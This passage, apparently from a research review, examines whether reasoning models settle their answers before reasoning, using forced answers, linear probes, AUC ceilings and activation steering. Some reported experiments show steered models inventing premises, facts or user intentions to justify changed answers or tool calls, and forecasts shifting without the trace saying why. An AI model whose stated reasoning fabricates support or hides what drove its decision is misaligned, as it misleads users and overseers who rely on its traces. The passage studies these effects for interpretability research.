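Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, conclude that forcing an answer partway through a trace shows which answer is available at that point, but not when the model decided. When they cut off Qwen3-14B's reasoning on a broad set of multiple-choice questions, its accuracy was 50.4% with no reasoning, 60.0% after at most 512 tokens and 76.6% after at most 8,192. When they let the model continue from partial traces where the forced answer was wrong, it reached the right answer somewhat more often than when it had to answer immediately, but 36% to 56% of the continuations kept the original wrong answer.

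In arithmetic, a forced answer often becomes correct only late in the trace. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports on two small Qwen models solving school maths problems. When forced to answer after the first step, each model gave the correct answer on less than 5% of the problems it eventually got right. Free continuations from that step might well have reached the right answer most of the time, as in the earlier multiplication example.

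*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports that models could often give the right answer straight after the prompt, became less able to do so partway through the working, and gave it reliably only near the end. A correct forced answer at the start therefore doesn't imply that the model has settled on it.

For forecasting, by contrast, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) found in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* that a forced answer before any reasoning largely recovered the model's eventual answer and confidence. They also used the spread of answers before reasoning to decide which questions needed a full trace, which cut token use by 30% to 47% without reducing accuracy. Of the forced-answer studies here, this one comes closest to supporting a settled distribution. A forecast can't be calculated the way a sum can, so reasoning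 may add less. But the answers could also be similar because the model reaches the same judgement again when it reasons.

Forcing a trace to end does not always stop the reasoning, either. In *&lt;/think&gt; Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026) tried to end traces early by inserting the marker that normally closes them. Two of their four models kept reasoning and later wrote a second closing marker in 16% to 34% of cases on average, and the other two did so in 1% to 3%. No model did this after closing the trace itself. Studies that require the answer in the very next token largely avoid the problem, but studies that let the model write freely after the marker may be measuring continued reasoning.

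### Does the draw come at the end?

The verdict is usually easy to predict from the finished trace. It would be hard to predict if the employer's model kept its odds at 0.70 throughout the trace and only then sampled the verdict. Bigelow and colleagues note that the last few tokens of a response are nearly certain given the text before them, which is why they looked for uncertainty earlier in the response.

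Carlon and colleagues took completed traces from reasoning models and picked the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability at the end. It matched the answer from the original run in 98.3% to 100% of cases, depending on the model, the benchmark and the settings. If the software samples the final answer like any other text, a trace that ends with the odds at 70 to 30 would produce a mismatch 30% of the time, so at most about 6% of those runs can have ended that way. Prompts with a wide spread of answers might be concentrated in that 6%, so the check is worth repeating on prompts like the employer's.

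The draw could also come slightly earlier, when the trace first states an answer. In one of Bigelow and colleagues' physics questions, the answer distribution hardly changed for most of the response. The model then wrote an equation that works out to 8.9, the correct option, but gave the result as 9.8. At that point the digit 9 had a probability of 54% and 8 had 29%. A late draw would produce this long stable stretch followed by a jump, but so would a model that reliably found the right equation and was unsure only how to evaluate it. In that case, the reasoning would matter a great deal, because a different equation would lead to different odds.

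### Does the draw come at the beginning?

Checking whether a jump occurs at the announcement of an answer or at a relevant consideration helps distinguish an early draw from reasoning. The actress example is ambiguous because naming Mia Sara both gives the answer and makes a claim about her date of birth. The model may have retrieved the wrong date and reasoned from it, or it may have drawn her name first and then written a sentence to fit.

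A recalled fact that isn't itself the answer is easier to interpret. In an informal test of a Qwen3 reasoning model with 30 billion parameters, one question depended on knowing where a structure lies in relation to a muscle. When the trace stated the position correctly, the share of continuations with the right answer rose from about 30% to about 80%. The first word of that statement had only a 14% chance of being sampled. Sampling therefore determined whether the fact entered the trace, and the answer then depended on it. This fits an answer that forms during reasoning much better than one drawn independently of the trace's content.

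Another question in the same test instead suggests an early draw. When the model wrote "Option H", having considered only some of the options, the share of right answers rose from about 30% to between 80% and 100%. An early draw predicts such a jump when the model announces an answer, but the model may already have had a reason for choosing H that it did not write down. Each estimate used only 20 continuations, and the tester picked striking examples from traces that ended correctly, so we would expect some upward jump.

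The wrong answers that a model considers along the way don't show whether it began with a settled distribution of answers. Scalena and colleagues compared different traces of the same maths problem and found that most of the temporary answers recurred from trace to trace. This might be because the model's initial state favours a fixed set of candidates, as the settled distribution account suggests. But a maths problem also leads different solvers through the same intermediate results, and some of those look like answers.

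## What can the model's internal state before reasoning reveal?

Prefix resampling tracks the odds of each verdict through a trace, while a probe can read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the trace exists. Predicting the verdict well from those activations doesn't by itself show that the model has already chosen. All 100 of the employer's runs share the same activations at that point, so the probe can at best recover the 0.70 chance of "yes", and can't pick out the 30 runs that will end in "no". This limits how well such a probe can score, and the limit is lower when the verdicts are more evenly split.

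### The best possible score

Researchers usually grade probes by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen run that ended in "yes" a higher score than a randomly chosen run that ended in "no", with a tie counting as half. Both runs are drawn from all the prompts in a test, so they can come from different prompts. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

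Suppose that half of a large set of hiring prompts lead to "yes" with probability p, which is above one half, and the other half with probability 1 − p. A perfect reader of the odds scores every run with the true odds of its prompt. A random "yes" run has probability p of coming from a prompt that leans towards "yes", and a random "no" run has probability p of coming from one that leans towards "no". Both happen with probability p², and then the "yes" run gets the higher score. The two runs tie if their prompts lean the same way, which has probability 2p(1 − p). So

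AUC = p² + ½ × 2p(1 − p) = p

If every prompt splits 70 to 30 in one direction or the other, even a predictor using the exact odds scores only 0.70. Settled odds of 95 to 5 would give a score of 0.95.

Real prompts differ in how likely each answer is, so suppose that a share f of the prompts are coin flips, half of the rest always give "yes", and the other half always give "no". A perfect reader then fails to separate a "yes" run from a "no" run only if both come from coin-flip prompts, which has probability f². It guesses correctly on half of those pairs, so its AUC is 1 − f²/2.

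| Prompts in the test | Best possible AUC | Chance that two runs of one prompt disagree |
|---|---|---|
| All 70/30, in either direction | 0.70 | 42% |
| Odds spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.83 | 33% |
| All 95/5, in either direction | 0.95 | 10% |
| 32% coin flips, the rest without spread | 0.95 | 16% |
| All 99/1, in either direction | 0.99 | 2% |
| 14% coin flips, the rest without spread | 0.99 | 7% |

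An AUC near 1 therefore means that for most prompts in the test, the sampled answers barely varied. They could still have varied widely for a minority of prompts, and a prompt like the employer's would be one of these.

A low score is harder to interpret, because it can come from a wide spread of answers or from a probe that fails to detect what the state determines. Suppose a model is asked whether 47 × 86 + 1,319 is more than 5,000. If it calculates correctly in every trace, its answers have no spread and the ceiling for such questions is 1. A probe could still score near 0.5 if nothing in the activations represents the result before the model calculates it.

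### Verdicts and tool calls

Cox and colleagues probed five small instruction-tuned models on four kinds of yes-or-no question. They read the activations at the colon of "Let's think step by step:", the last token before the trace. They built a simple probe from 500 training questions by averaging the activations for those the model answered "yes" and subtracting the average for those it answered "no". They then scored new questions by how closely their activations lined up with this difference.

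The last column of the table shows the largest share of 50/50 prompts consistent with each of their scores, based on the coin-flip formula and ignoring sampling error.

| Task | AUC across the five models | Average accuracy gain from reasoning | Most coin-flip prompts allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988 to 1.000 | 1.2 points | 3% to 15% |
| Acceptable social behaviour | 0.993 to 0.998 | −0.2 points | 6% to 12% |
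| Plausible sports sentences | 0.808 to 0.961 | 9.4 points | 28% to 62% |
| Logical deduction | 0.688 to 0.878 | 9.7 points | 49% to 79% |

For questions about anachronisms and social behaviour, the model's activations before reasoning already predicted nearly every final answer. This is consistent with a settled answer, but it also means that few of these questions can have produced answers that varied much between sampled traces. A typical anachronism question describes a soldier at Iwo Jima speaking into an iPhone, and a model's answer to that is unlikely to vary.

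For logical deduction, Cox and colleagues suggest that the models work out the answer during the trace, since reasoning helped most there. But Gemma 2 9B, which gained the most from reasoning on this task (24 points), also had the best probe of the five models, at 0.878. Gemma 2 2B gained nothing from reasoning and had the worst probe, at 0.688. It was right only 62% of the time on questions with two options, so it may have been guessing, and guesses probably vary from run to run. Some of the low probe scores could therefore reflect a spread of answers across runs. The study describes only one sampled answer per question, at temperature 0.7, so its data can't show whether they do.

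The probes also seem to detect something broader than a choice of answer. When the researchers converted the probe directions into words, they tended to get general concepts, such as "impossible" for anachronisms. A model can represent a sentence as impossible while it processes the prompt, then reach the matching verdict in every trace. Whether that counts as an answer already in place depends partly on the definition. Testing whether the verdict depends on this signal requires changing the activations.

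The probes did considerably worse on GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model, in every task except anachronisms, where the AUC still exceeded 0.9. Cox and colleagues suggest that training rewards reasoning models for deciding on an answer in the trace.

Esakkiraja and colleagues probed two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, for a different kind of decision, whether to call an external tool or reply in text, and got higher scores. Across two benchmarks, the probes' AUC before the first reasoning token was above 0.95 in three of the four model-benchmark combinations and above 0.90 in the fourth. It dropped noticeably about 5% of the way into the trace, then rose to almost 1 by the end.

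They attribute the dip to uncertainty that the thinking process introduces. But the opening of a trace adds information about the run, so an ideal predictor that saw it along with the prompt could not do worse than one that saw only the prompt. The dip more likely comes from the method. A linear probe uses the activations at a single token, and early in a trace those may mostly concern the next few words.

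The probe's readings before the trace and at its end agreed more than 80% of the time, and the later reading almost always matched the model's decision. So in up to a fifth of runs, the model's decision differed from the first reading. Suppose the model was equally likely to make either decision on 32% of the prompts and always made the same decision on each of the others. A probe that read these probabilities perfectly would have an AUC of 0.95 and predict the decision correctly in 84% of runs, which is close to the reported results. The results would look similar if each prompt always led to the same decision and the probe misread some of them. Running each prompt a second time would show which explanation is closer to the truth, but the paper describes no repeated runs.

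### Easy and hard questions

*Reasoning Theater* covers much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters and GPT-OSS 120B. Its probes take a learned weighted combination of the activations of all the tokens so far and predict which of four options the model will choose. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, a set of questions that mostly require recall, the best of these probes was right 88% of the time, averaged over all positions in the text. A linear probe on single tokens was right 32% of the time, close to the 25% expected by chance. This supports the explanation that the dip comes from a limit of single-token probes.

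On the recall questions, the probes were accurate from the beginning of the trace. In 215 of 522 traces from DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence in the final answer was at least 90% throughout. On a question about what people meant by the term "New World Order", the probe's confidence in the final answer was high from the start, yet the trace went through all four options three times.

On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy started near chance and rose gradually. The researchers had trained the probes on the recall questions, so a mismatch between the two question sets could have lowered accuracy. However, forced answers also started near chance, and retraining the DeepSeek-R1 probe on about 20 of the science questions made almost no difference.

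The answer could be decoded earlier in larger models than in smaller ones. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, probe accuracy on the recall questions began near chance and rose steeply only in the second half of the trace. A large model that has learned a fact will probably give the same answer in nearly every run, so the probes' high scores are weak evidence about prompts whose answers vary widely between runs. The study sampled at temperatures of 0.6 and 1.0 but does not report sampling any question repeatedly.

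Even a confident reading can be wrong about how a run will end. On a question about Python 3, the probe first predicted an option that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90%. At the 38th step, the trace addressed the difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another option. This is not a fault in the probe, since a 90% reading should be wrong about one time in ten. But it does show that a large shift in the odds can coincide with the trace turning to a new point.

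A probe can also do well by recognising how hard a question is. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, trained probes to predict whether a model would solve a maths problem. After four reasoning tokens, the AUC was 0.84. But the test used equal numbers of easy and hard problems, and Qwen3-8B, one of the two models, solved 85.1% of the easy ones and 32.1% of the hard ones. Predicting from the difficulty group alone would give an AUC of about 0.77. The probe's AUC was 0.77 on the easy problems alone and 0.72 on the hard ones alone.

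David used greedy decoding, so each problem had only one outcome and the ceiling was 1. The missing 0.16 must therefore come from information that the probe could not extract or that the model had not yet computed, rather than from variation in outcomes.

### A decision that appears late

The wording of a prompt often suggests the likely answer, so a probe that detects this wording in the model's internal state can predict the answer even if the model has not decided yet. In *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026), Qwen3-8B read part of a group conversation and decided whether an assistant should speak or stay silent. Mendi and Bent compared their probes with a classifier that saw only the text to test whether wording could explain the probes' predictions.

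| Reading | AUC |
|---|---|
| Text of the prompt only | 0.631 |
| Activations before reasoning | 0.664 |
| Activations at 25%, 50% and 75% of the trace | 0.64 to 0.68 |
| Activations at the end of the trace | 0.976 |

The activations before reasoning predicted the decision barely better than the text alone, and the decision became readable only in the last quarter of the trace. The test used only 196 examples, but the jump in readability at the end is too large to be noise. Mendi and Bent also trained a version of the model to decide without reasoning. Activations at the end of the prompt predicted that version's decision with an AUC of 0.997, compared with 0.621 for the text alone. A linear probe can therefore find a decision at that position when the model forms one there.

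The paper's later training runs suggest that a wide spread of answers does not explain the 0.664. Those runs sampled eight traces per prompt at a temperature of 0.8, and in about 15 of every 16 groups, all eight traces earned the same reward. The reward depended on whether the decision was right, and there were only two possible decisions, so equal rewards imply equal decisions. If the probed prompts behaved similarly, the ceiling was close to 1. The model would then have reached the same decision nearly every time, even though a linear probe could find no sign of it beforehand. This fits an answer that forms during reasoning, and it is a real example of samples agreeing without a readable prior answer.

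The inference is open to doubt because the training prompts may have differed from the probed ones and the agreement depended heavily on the settings. With 16 traces per prompt at a temperature of 1, only about 3 groups in 16 were unanimous. The early signal also varied with the format. Most of the probing used short three-line excerpts, but on complete conversations, the activations before reasoning predicted the decision modestly better than the text did.

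A separate probe of the model's state before reasoning predicted what kind of help the conversation needed, such as correcting a factual error or defining a concept. With five categories, it was right 51% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing and about 29% for probes trained on shuffled labels. Accuracy fell to 34% by the end of the trace. Since the category is a property of the conversation, the result mainly shows that the model had encoded the conversation's content. But we should expect this result if the answer forms during reasoning, with the state before the trace indicating which considerations matter and the trace turning them into a decision.

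### Reading the odds themselves

All of these probes were trained on single outcomes. Training a probe on the spread of sampled answers tests more directly whether the state encodes the odds. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) did this in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, before reasoning models were common. They asked each factual question ten times at a temperature of 1 and grouped the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. They then calculated the entropy of the groups and trained a linear probe to predict whether it was high or low.

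The probe worked on several models with up to 70 billion parameters. When it read the activations near the end of an answer, its AUC was between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and the questions. It did only slightly worse when it read the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Part of this success came from a set of biomedical questions that included many yes-or-no questions, which allow fewer different answers. Kossen and colleagues think a probe could score very well on that set with Llama-2-7B just by recognising the yes-or-no questions.

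In a more reassuring check, adding a passage with the answer to each prompt raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy from 26% to 78% and lowered the measured entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions fell too, although it had not been trained on prompts with such passages.

These answers averaged about 15 characters, or about 100 in a longer version of the task. For an answer of one or two words, the network has to compute the probabilities of the possible first words at the position the probe reads, so much of the information about the spread of answers must be present there. A reasoning model at the same position only has to compute the probabilities of the first word of its trace, which may be "Okay" whatever its final answer. Entropy also doesn't show which answer is more likely, since it is the same for a 70 to 30 split as for a 30 to 70 split.

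Sarfati and colleagues gave their forecasting model, EF-32B, an empty reasoning block and read its probabilities for the possible answers in a single pass, without training a probe. When they then let the model reason, the probability became more concentrated on the leading candidate for two thirds of the questions.

This sharpening proves little by itself, because a finished trace leaves each candidate's probability near 1 or 0 whichever account is correct. How often the leading candidate becomes the final answer matters more. If its probability is 0.60 when the model answers immediately but 90% of complete runs end with it, the reasoning favoured it more than its initial probability would predict.

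Sarfati and colleagues also trained a probe and tested whether its reading changed when they removed a news article from the prompt or inserted a distraction. Across 1,792 cases, the size of the change in the probe's reading had a rank correlation of 0.565 with the change in the model's forecast, compared with 0.215 for changes in the reasoning text. In 119 cases where the forecast moved but the reasoning did not mention why, the probe's reading still tended to move with the forecast. The activations can therefore reflect shifts in the forecast that a reader of the trace would miss.

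The most direct attempt to read a full answer distribution comes from Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*. They measured the odds of each answer at many points in a trace by prefix resampling, then trained linear probes to predict those odds from the activations at the same points. They graded the probes by KL divergence, which compares the measured odds o with the predicted odds ô:

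KL = Σ o × ln(o / ô)

The loss is 0 when the predicted probability matches the true one. For a yes-or-no prompt with a true probability of 0.70, a prediction of 0.47 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a prediction just under 0.40 gives about 0.19.

The model was Llama-3.2 3B, working on algebra questions. For comparison, probes were also trained on the activations of another model, Gemma-2 2B, as it processed the same text. If the odds could be predicted from the text alone, both sets of probes should do about equally well.

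| Prediction | KL loss |
|---|---|
| All answers equally likely | 1.53 |
| Always the most common answer | 0.85 |
| Probe on the other model's activations | 0.19 |
| Probe on the model's own activations | 0.11 |

Most of the improvement over the baselines appeared with both models, so the text carries much of the information. The remaining gap suggests that Llama's activations contain extra information about its own odds, but it might also arise because Llama is the larger model and may be better at algebra.

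The test provides only limited evidence about the state before reasoning. Zur and colleagues used only ten questions and probed positions inside traces, where sampled text had already changed the odds. They also tested the probes on held-out positions from the same questions. Neighbouring positions share almost all their text and usually have similar odds, so a probe could do well by detecting which question it was and roughly how far the trace had got.

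There may also have been little uncertainty for the probes to detect. If they predicted odds over the questions' five options, a uniform guess would have a loss of ln 5, or 1.61, minus the average entropy of the measured odds. A loss of 1.53 therefore implies an average entropy of 0.08, less than that of a 98 to 2 split. At most positions, the probes would have been detecting which answer dominated, and only occasionally a close split like the employer's.

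### A test on prompts with a wide spread

A better test would start with prompts whose answers vary. The employer could write several hundred hiring prompts with different jobs and CVs, run each one 20 times, and keep those that get a "yes" in 20% to 80% of runs. The measured odds should come from new runs, because some prompts will have been selected by chance and their true odds will be more extreme.

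*Context–Answer Metamodels* (2026) already uses part of this design. It covers 2,660 chat prompts with four sampled answers each, and every method that sees only the prompt has to give all four answers the same probability. Four answers are too few to estimate the odds for one prompt precisely, but they are enough to estimate the average spread across a whole set. Even two are enough for that, because the share of prompts on which two runs disagree estimates the last column of the first table. The other probing studies could estimate their own ceilings by running each test prompt once more.

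Checking whether a probe predicts the probability of a given verdict on each prompt takes far more runs. Suppose the true probabilities for the test prompts are spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.8. With 10 runs per prompt, the measured frequencies are so noisy that even a perfect probe's predictions would correlate with them at only 0.76. With 100 runs, the correlation could reach 0.97. A probe can learn these probabilities from just one run per prompt if it trains on enough prompts, because the usual training loss is lowest when its predictions equal the true probabilities.

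The experimenter should check calibration separately for each prompt. Suppose a probe gives "yes" a probability of 0.70 on each of 100 prompts. If 70 of the prompts always end in "yes" and the other 30 always end in "no", the probe is perfectly calibrated on average but wrong about the odds for every prompt. *Reasoning Theater* reports well-calibrated probes for DeepSeek-R1, but it pooled the questions, so its curves can't rule this out. If the probe reads the true odds and each prompt is run 100 times, the prompts' frequencies of "yes" should cluster around 0.70 with a standard deviation of about 0.05.

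Text-only baselines need to be strong, since simple word counts may miss what a capable reader would notice. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) describes training an external model to predict, from a single trace, properties that researchers normally measure by resampling. A similar model could predict the odds from the hiring prompt alone. If it did as well as the probe, the state might still encode the odds, but the probe's success would no longer be evidence of that. Edits that shift the odds without changing the applicant's merits would help show whether the probe reads the model's odds or infers them from the applicant's qualifications. If moving the education section lowers the share of "yes" from 70% to 55%, a probe that reads the model's odds should predict the drop, while a baseline that predicts from qualifications should not.

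Forcing an answer before any reasoning could help distinguish a noisy settled answer from a settled distribution on these prompts. If the model had settled on "yes" and sampling noise turned 30% of its traces to "no", the forced answer should be "yes" almost every time. If it had settled on a distribution, the forced answer could also split 70 to 30, unless skipping the reasoning changes the draw. Even an accurate probe wouldn't show whether the answer forms during reasoning. If the probe fails, the version of the model that Mendi and Bent trained to answer without reasoning is a useful control, because finding a decision there would show that the method can detect one.

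To find where sampling determines the answer, an experimenter can test a probe at successive positions in pairs of runs that share a prompt but end in different answers. Before the first sampled token, both runs have the same internal state, so the probe must score exactly 0.5, and a higher score would mean there is a mistake in the experiment. Any later rise comes from the sampled text.

Kirin (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, using a 2.6-billion-parameter model that applies the same layers four times to every token. The model answered each logic question four times. The probe read the first 48 tokens of reasoning, using only traces that had not stated an answer by that point. When one answer to a question was right and another was wrong, the probe gave the right one a higher score 74% of the time. Question difficulty can't explain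 this, because both answers are to the same question.

The ceiling formula shows roughly how far the odds had moved. If a question starts at 50 to 50, and 48 tokens move half of its traces to 0.74 and the other half to 0.26, a perfect reader would score 0.74. Those tokens would account for 23% of the variance in the outcome, which is a substantial early shift but leaves most of the uncertainty unresolved.

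The estimate comes from only 73 pairs, so its range is wide, from about 64% to 84%. Kirin found no clear result on school maths problems or on a related model. A language model trained to read the same 48 tokens did about as well as the probe, so the early difference was largely visible in the text. The signal was strongest when the wrong trace went on to state its answer sooner than the right one. The probe may therefore have been detecting that a trace would answer early, which could mean that the model had already drawn a wrong answer or that it was about to skip a step it needed.

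## Does changing the internal state move a fixed answer or shift the odds?

A probe can predict the employer's verdicts from features that the model never uses to reach them. Steering tests whether changing the activations changes the answers.

### Building a steering vector

As their steering vector, w, Cox and colleagues reused their probe, the difference between average activations just before the trace:

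w = (average activation for "yes" questions) − (average activation for "no" questions)

They then replaced each activation x in one layer with x + αw. A positive strength α pushes towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no".

The vector captures whatever differs on average between the two groups of questions. If the employer built a vector from many hiring prompts, it would contrast applicants the model tends to invite with those it tends to reject, and might represent something like "well qualified". Subtracting it could have the same effect as weakening the CV, so a model that reasons carefully from the CV should then change its verdict. Using 100 runs of a single prompt wouldn't avoid this problem, because those runs share the same activations before the trace and the difference would be exactly zero.

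### What a flip rate counts

The flip rate is the share of prompts whose answer changes under steering. Researchers usually calculate it from one unsteered and one steered answer per prompt.

Suppose 100 prompts each have a 70% chance of "yes" and gave "yes" in their unsteered run. If steering lowers that chance to 30% for every prompt, about 70 prompts will flip to "no". The same number will flip if all 100 prompts instead have a settled "yes" and steering replaces it with a settled "no" in 70 of them. A second steered run of each prompt would distinguish the two cases, since the two steered runs would give different answers on about 42% of prompts in the first case and on none in the second.

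Some flips also happen without any steering. If a prompt has 70 to 30 odds in favor of "yes" and the first run gave "yes", an unsteered rerun will give "no" 30% of the time. A flip rate under steering therefore needs a baseline from fresh runs with the steering strength set to zero.

### Invented premises and unsupported conclusions

Cox and colleagues steered each model towards the wrong answer on questions it had answered correctly, raising the strength in steps of 2 up to 20. They compared this with steering by random vectors of the same length at right angles to w. The steering vector flipped more answers than the random vectors in all five instruction-tuned models. The gap was widest in the two largest models, mainly because random vectors affected them less.

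The flip rate for random vectors generally levelled off near 50%, which is what guessing would produce on a yes-or-no question. Damage that reduces the model to guessing pulls the log-odds towards zero, whereas control over the answer can push them past zero. A flip rate well above 50% is therefore hard to attribute to damage alone. At high strengths, many outputs contained no readable answer, which ended most of the sweeps early.

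Cox and colleagues then had GPT-5-mini judge the traces that led to wrong answers under steering. Some contained an invented premise, such as Lionel Messi being a basketball player. Others had true premises but a conclusion that did not follow. In one, the model correctly noted that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, then rejected the statement that they were. In a random sample of 200 judged traces, 47 had only an invented premise, 40 had only an unsupported conclusion, and 108 had both faults. The judge rated the other five sound. When it classified the same traces again, it gave the same label 81.5% of the time. Traces with both faults became more common as steering strength increased, so at least some of the flips probably involved damaged reasoning.

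When a trace contains an invented premise, steering may have changed the answer, and the model then wrote the premise to justify it. Or steering may have changed what the model took to be true, and the model reasoned from there. Cox and colleagues consider unsupported conclusions more revealing, because the answer changed even though the written reasoning did not support the new one.

However, they added the vector at every token after the prompt, including the tokens of the final answer. They say that part of the effect may come from pushing the answer directly, and they take no position on whether steering edits a prior commitment. A direct push would leave the reasoning intact and change only the last step, as in the limes trace. They had randomised whether "yes" was option A or B, so the vector could not just favour a letter, but it could still change which option seemed right when the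 model answered. They suggest testing this by switching the vector off before the answer, but leave that to future work.

Steering hardly worked on GPT-OSS 20B, the only reasoning model they tried. It flipped barely more answers than random vectors did, even on anachronisms, where the probe still predicted the answer well. This fits their suggestion that reasoning models decide on an answer in the trace, but the steering method may also not suit the model's architecture. GPT-OSS 20B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its subnetworks, and Esakkiraja and colleagues left it out of their steering experiments because they thought it needed a different technique.

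### Flip rates and longer deliberation

Esakkiraja and colleagues steered two other reasoning models. They built a vector by contrasting activations from just before the trace on prompts where the model called a tool with those on prompts where it did not. They then used the vector to try to remove or add a tool call, testing each direction on 100 new prompts. The table gives the flip rates at three increasing steering strengths.

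| Model and benchmark | Tool call removed | Tool call added |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 10%, 26%, 49% | 16%, 38%, 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 6%, 12%, 26% | 11%, 32%, 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 10%, 9%, 11% | 3%, 13%, 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 9%, 27%, 58% | 29%, 52%, 79% |

A control vector for an unrelated true-or-false distinction flipped no decisions. One reading of the earlier probe results was that the model was equally likely to make either decision on about a third of the prompts. In that case, with ordinary sampling, about 16% of decisions should have flipped by chance. The absence of flips suggests that most decisions were stable from run to run, unless greedy decoding made them so.

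In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Qwen3-4B explained without steering that it could not play the song, but with steering it set the volume to 100. When steering added a tool call on When2Call, Qwen3-4B usually justified the call by inventing facts, default values or user intentions. This was the main change in 53 of the 58 flips that two judge models classified the same way. When steering removed a call, the most common change was longer hedging.

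Steering also made many traces longer. On When2Call prompts where steering removed Qwen3-4B's tool call, the average trace grew from 537 to 741 tokens. Where the model still made the call, the average grew from 208 to 477. Esakkiraja and colleagues interpret the extra text as the model resisting the steering or rationalising it.

In all eight combinations of model, benchmark and steering direction that Esakkiraja and colleagues report, prompts whose decisions flipped had longer traces on average even before steering. Close decisions may take longer to reason about and be easier to flip, as we would expect if steering shifts the odds. But the steering vector also stayed on throughout generation, so it acted on more tokens in longer traces. The same problem affects their comparison with reasoning switched off. At the highest strength, steering flipped 26% to 62% of Qwen3-4B's decisions with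 reasoning and 18% to 29% without it. Reasoning may have amplified a small initial push, or the vector may have had more effect because it acted on more tokens.

### Steering before and after a change in the odds

Zur and colleagues measured how steering changed the odds of an answer, rather than whether it flipped a single response. They chose four questions on which Llama-3.2 3B gave its most common answer in only 4 to 6 of 10 runs. To build a steering vector for a target answer, they compared activations from 500 traces that reached it with activations from 500 that did not. They had to use activations from inside the traces because runs of the same question are identical until the trace begins. From each token of a response, they sampled 10 continuations with the vector applied throughout. They defined steering success as the target answer's share of these continuations minus its share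 without steering.

One question asked for the profit or loss on a book. Steering towards "3% profit" worked fairly well until the response reached the word "loss", where the unsteered odds shifted to favour "3% loss". Success then dropped almost to zero. Across the tokens of this response, the logarithm of steering success had a correlation of 0.57 with the logarithm of the target answer's unsteered probability. The average correlation over the four questions was 0.64. Zur and colleagues conclude that steering works best while the model is still uncertain.

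But a steering vector that added the same amount, say 2, to the target's log-odds at every token would produce much the same pattern, because success is measured as a difference in probability.

| Probability without steering | Probability with steering | Steering success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.006 |

Sampling ten continuations would almost never reveal the change in the last row. The drop after "loss" therefore shows only that the odds had moved too far for the vector to reverse them, and the vector may still have been shifting them. The vectors also came from late in the traces, where the answer had probably already appeared in the text, so they may represent a stated answer more than a leaning towards one.

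### Edits that stop before the answer

In all three studies, the vector was still active when the model gave its answer. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, tested much shorter edits, steering only at the last token of the prompt, or at five tokens starting there, and then letting the model write freely. On maths problems, these edits still influenced whether the final answer, which came after all the reasoning, appeared in a box or in plain text. Zhu and Zhu note that the edit might have created a lasting internal state, or it might have changed the early text, which then influenced the rest, but their experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

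In *REACT*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) separated these two routes in a study of harmful requests. They edited the activations of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model once, at the third token of its trace. In 94% of the cases they could compare, the edit changed the next word from "I" to "the". They then tested the edit and the changed word separately.

| Intervention | Change in share of fully safe responses |
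|---|---|
| Edit, with the next word free to change | +50.7 points |
| Changed next word, no edit | +49.6 points |
| Edit, with the original next word forced | −0.2 points |

Nearly all of the effect came through a single word. This looks like an early draw, but the new word could also have started a different line of reasoning. A refusal may also depend more on the opening words than a hiring verdict does.

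An edit at the first token of the trace raised the share of safe responses by only about 6 points. The model nearly always began with "Okay, so", which left little for an edit there to change. But an edit at the end of the prompt, with a vector trained for that position, raised the share from 29% to 71%. A failed edit may therefore mean only that the experimenter chose the wrong vector or position.

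### Measuring the odds at each strength

To test the accounts on hiring prompts, an experimenter could edit only the activations at the end of the prompt. They would need to run each prompt many times at each of several edit strengths to plot the log-odds of "yes" against strength.

Two papers describe parts of this design. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes adding a vector only at the last token of the prompt, after choosing the layer and strength on separate questions. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes replacing activations from one prompt with those from another before reasoning begins, then regenerating the whole response. That experiment used greedy decoding, so each edit produced only one answer and gave no estimate of the odds.

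Log-odds are a natural scale because the network's last layer computes each token's score as a weighted sum of activations. If we ignore normalisation, adding a vector just before that layer changes the difference between the scores for "yes" and "no" in proportion to α:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b + aα

Here b is the log-odds without steering and a is the effect of one unit of strength. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) found a similar relationship when they steered a model's internal activations. They asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it would say statements typical of a given persona, such as a psychopath. The log-odds of matching the persona changed roughly linearly with steering strength, except at large strengths. The model answered yes or no immediately, so the relationship may not hold when a model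 writes a long reasoning trace first.

The next table shows two ways steering could change the employer's odds from 70:30 to 30:70. In the last column, steering replaces a settled "yes" with a settled "no", and sampling derails 30% of traces before and after.

| Strength | "Yes" if the odds shift smoothly | "Yes" if a settled answer switches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
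| 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

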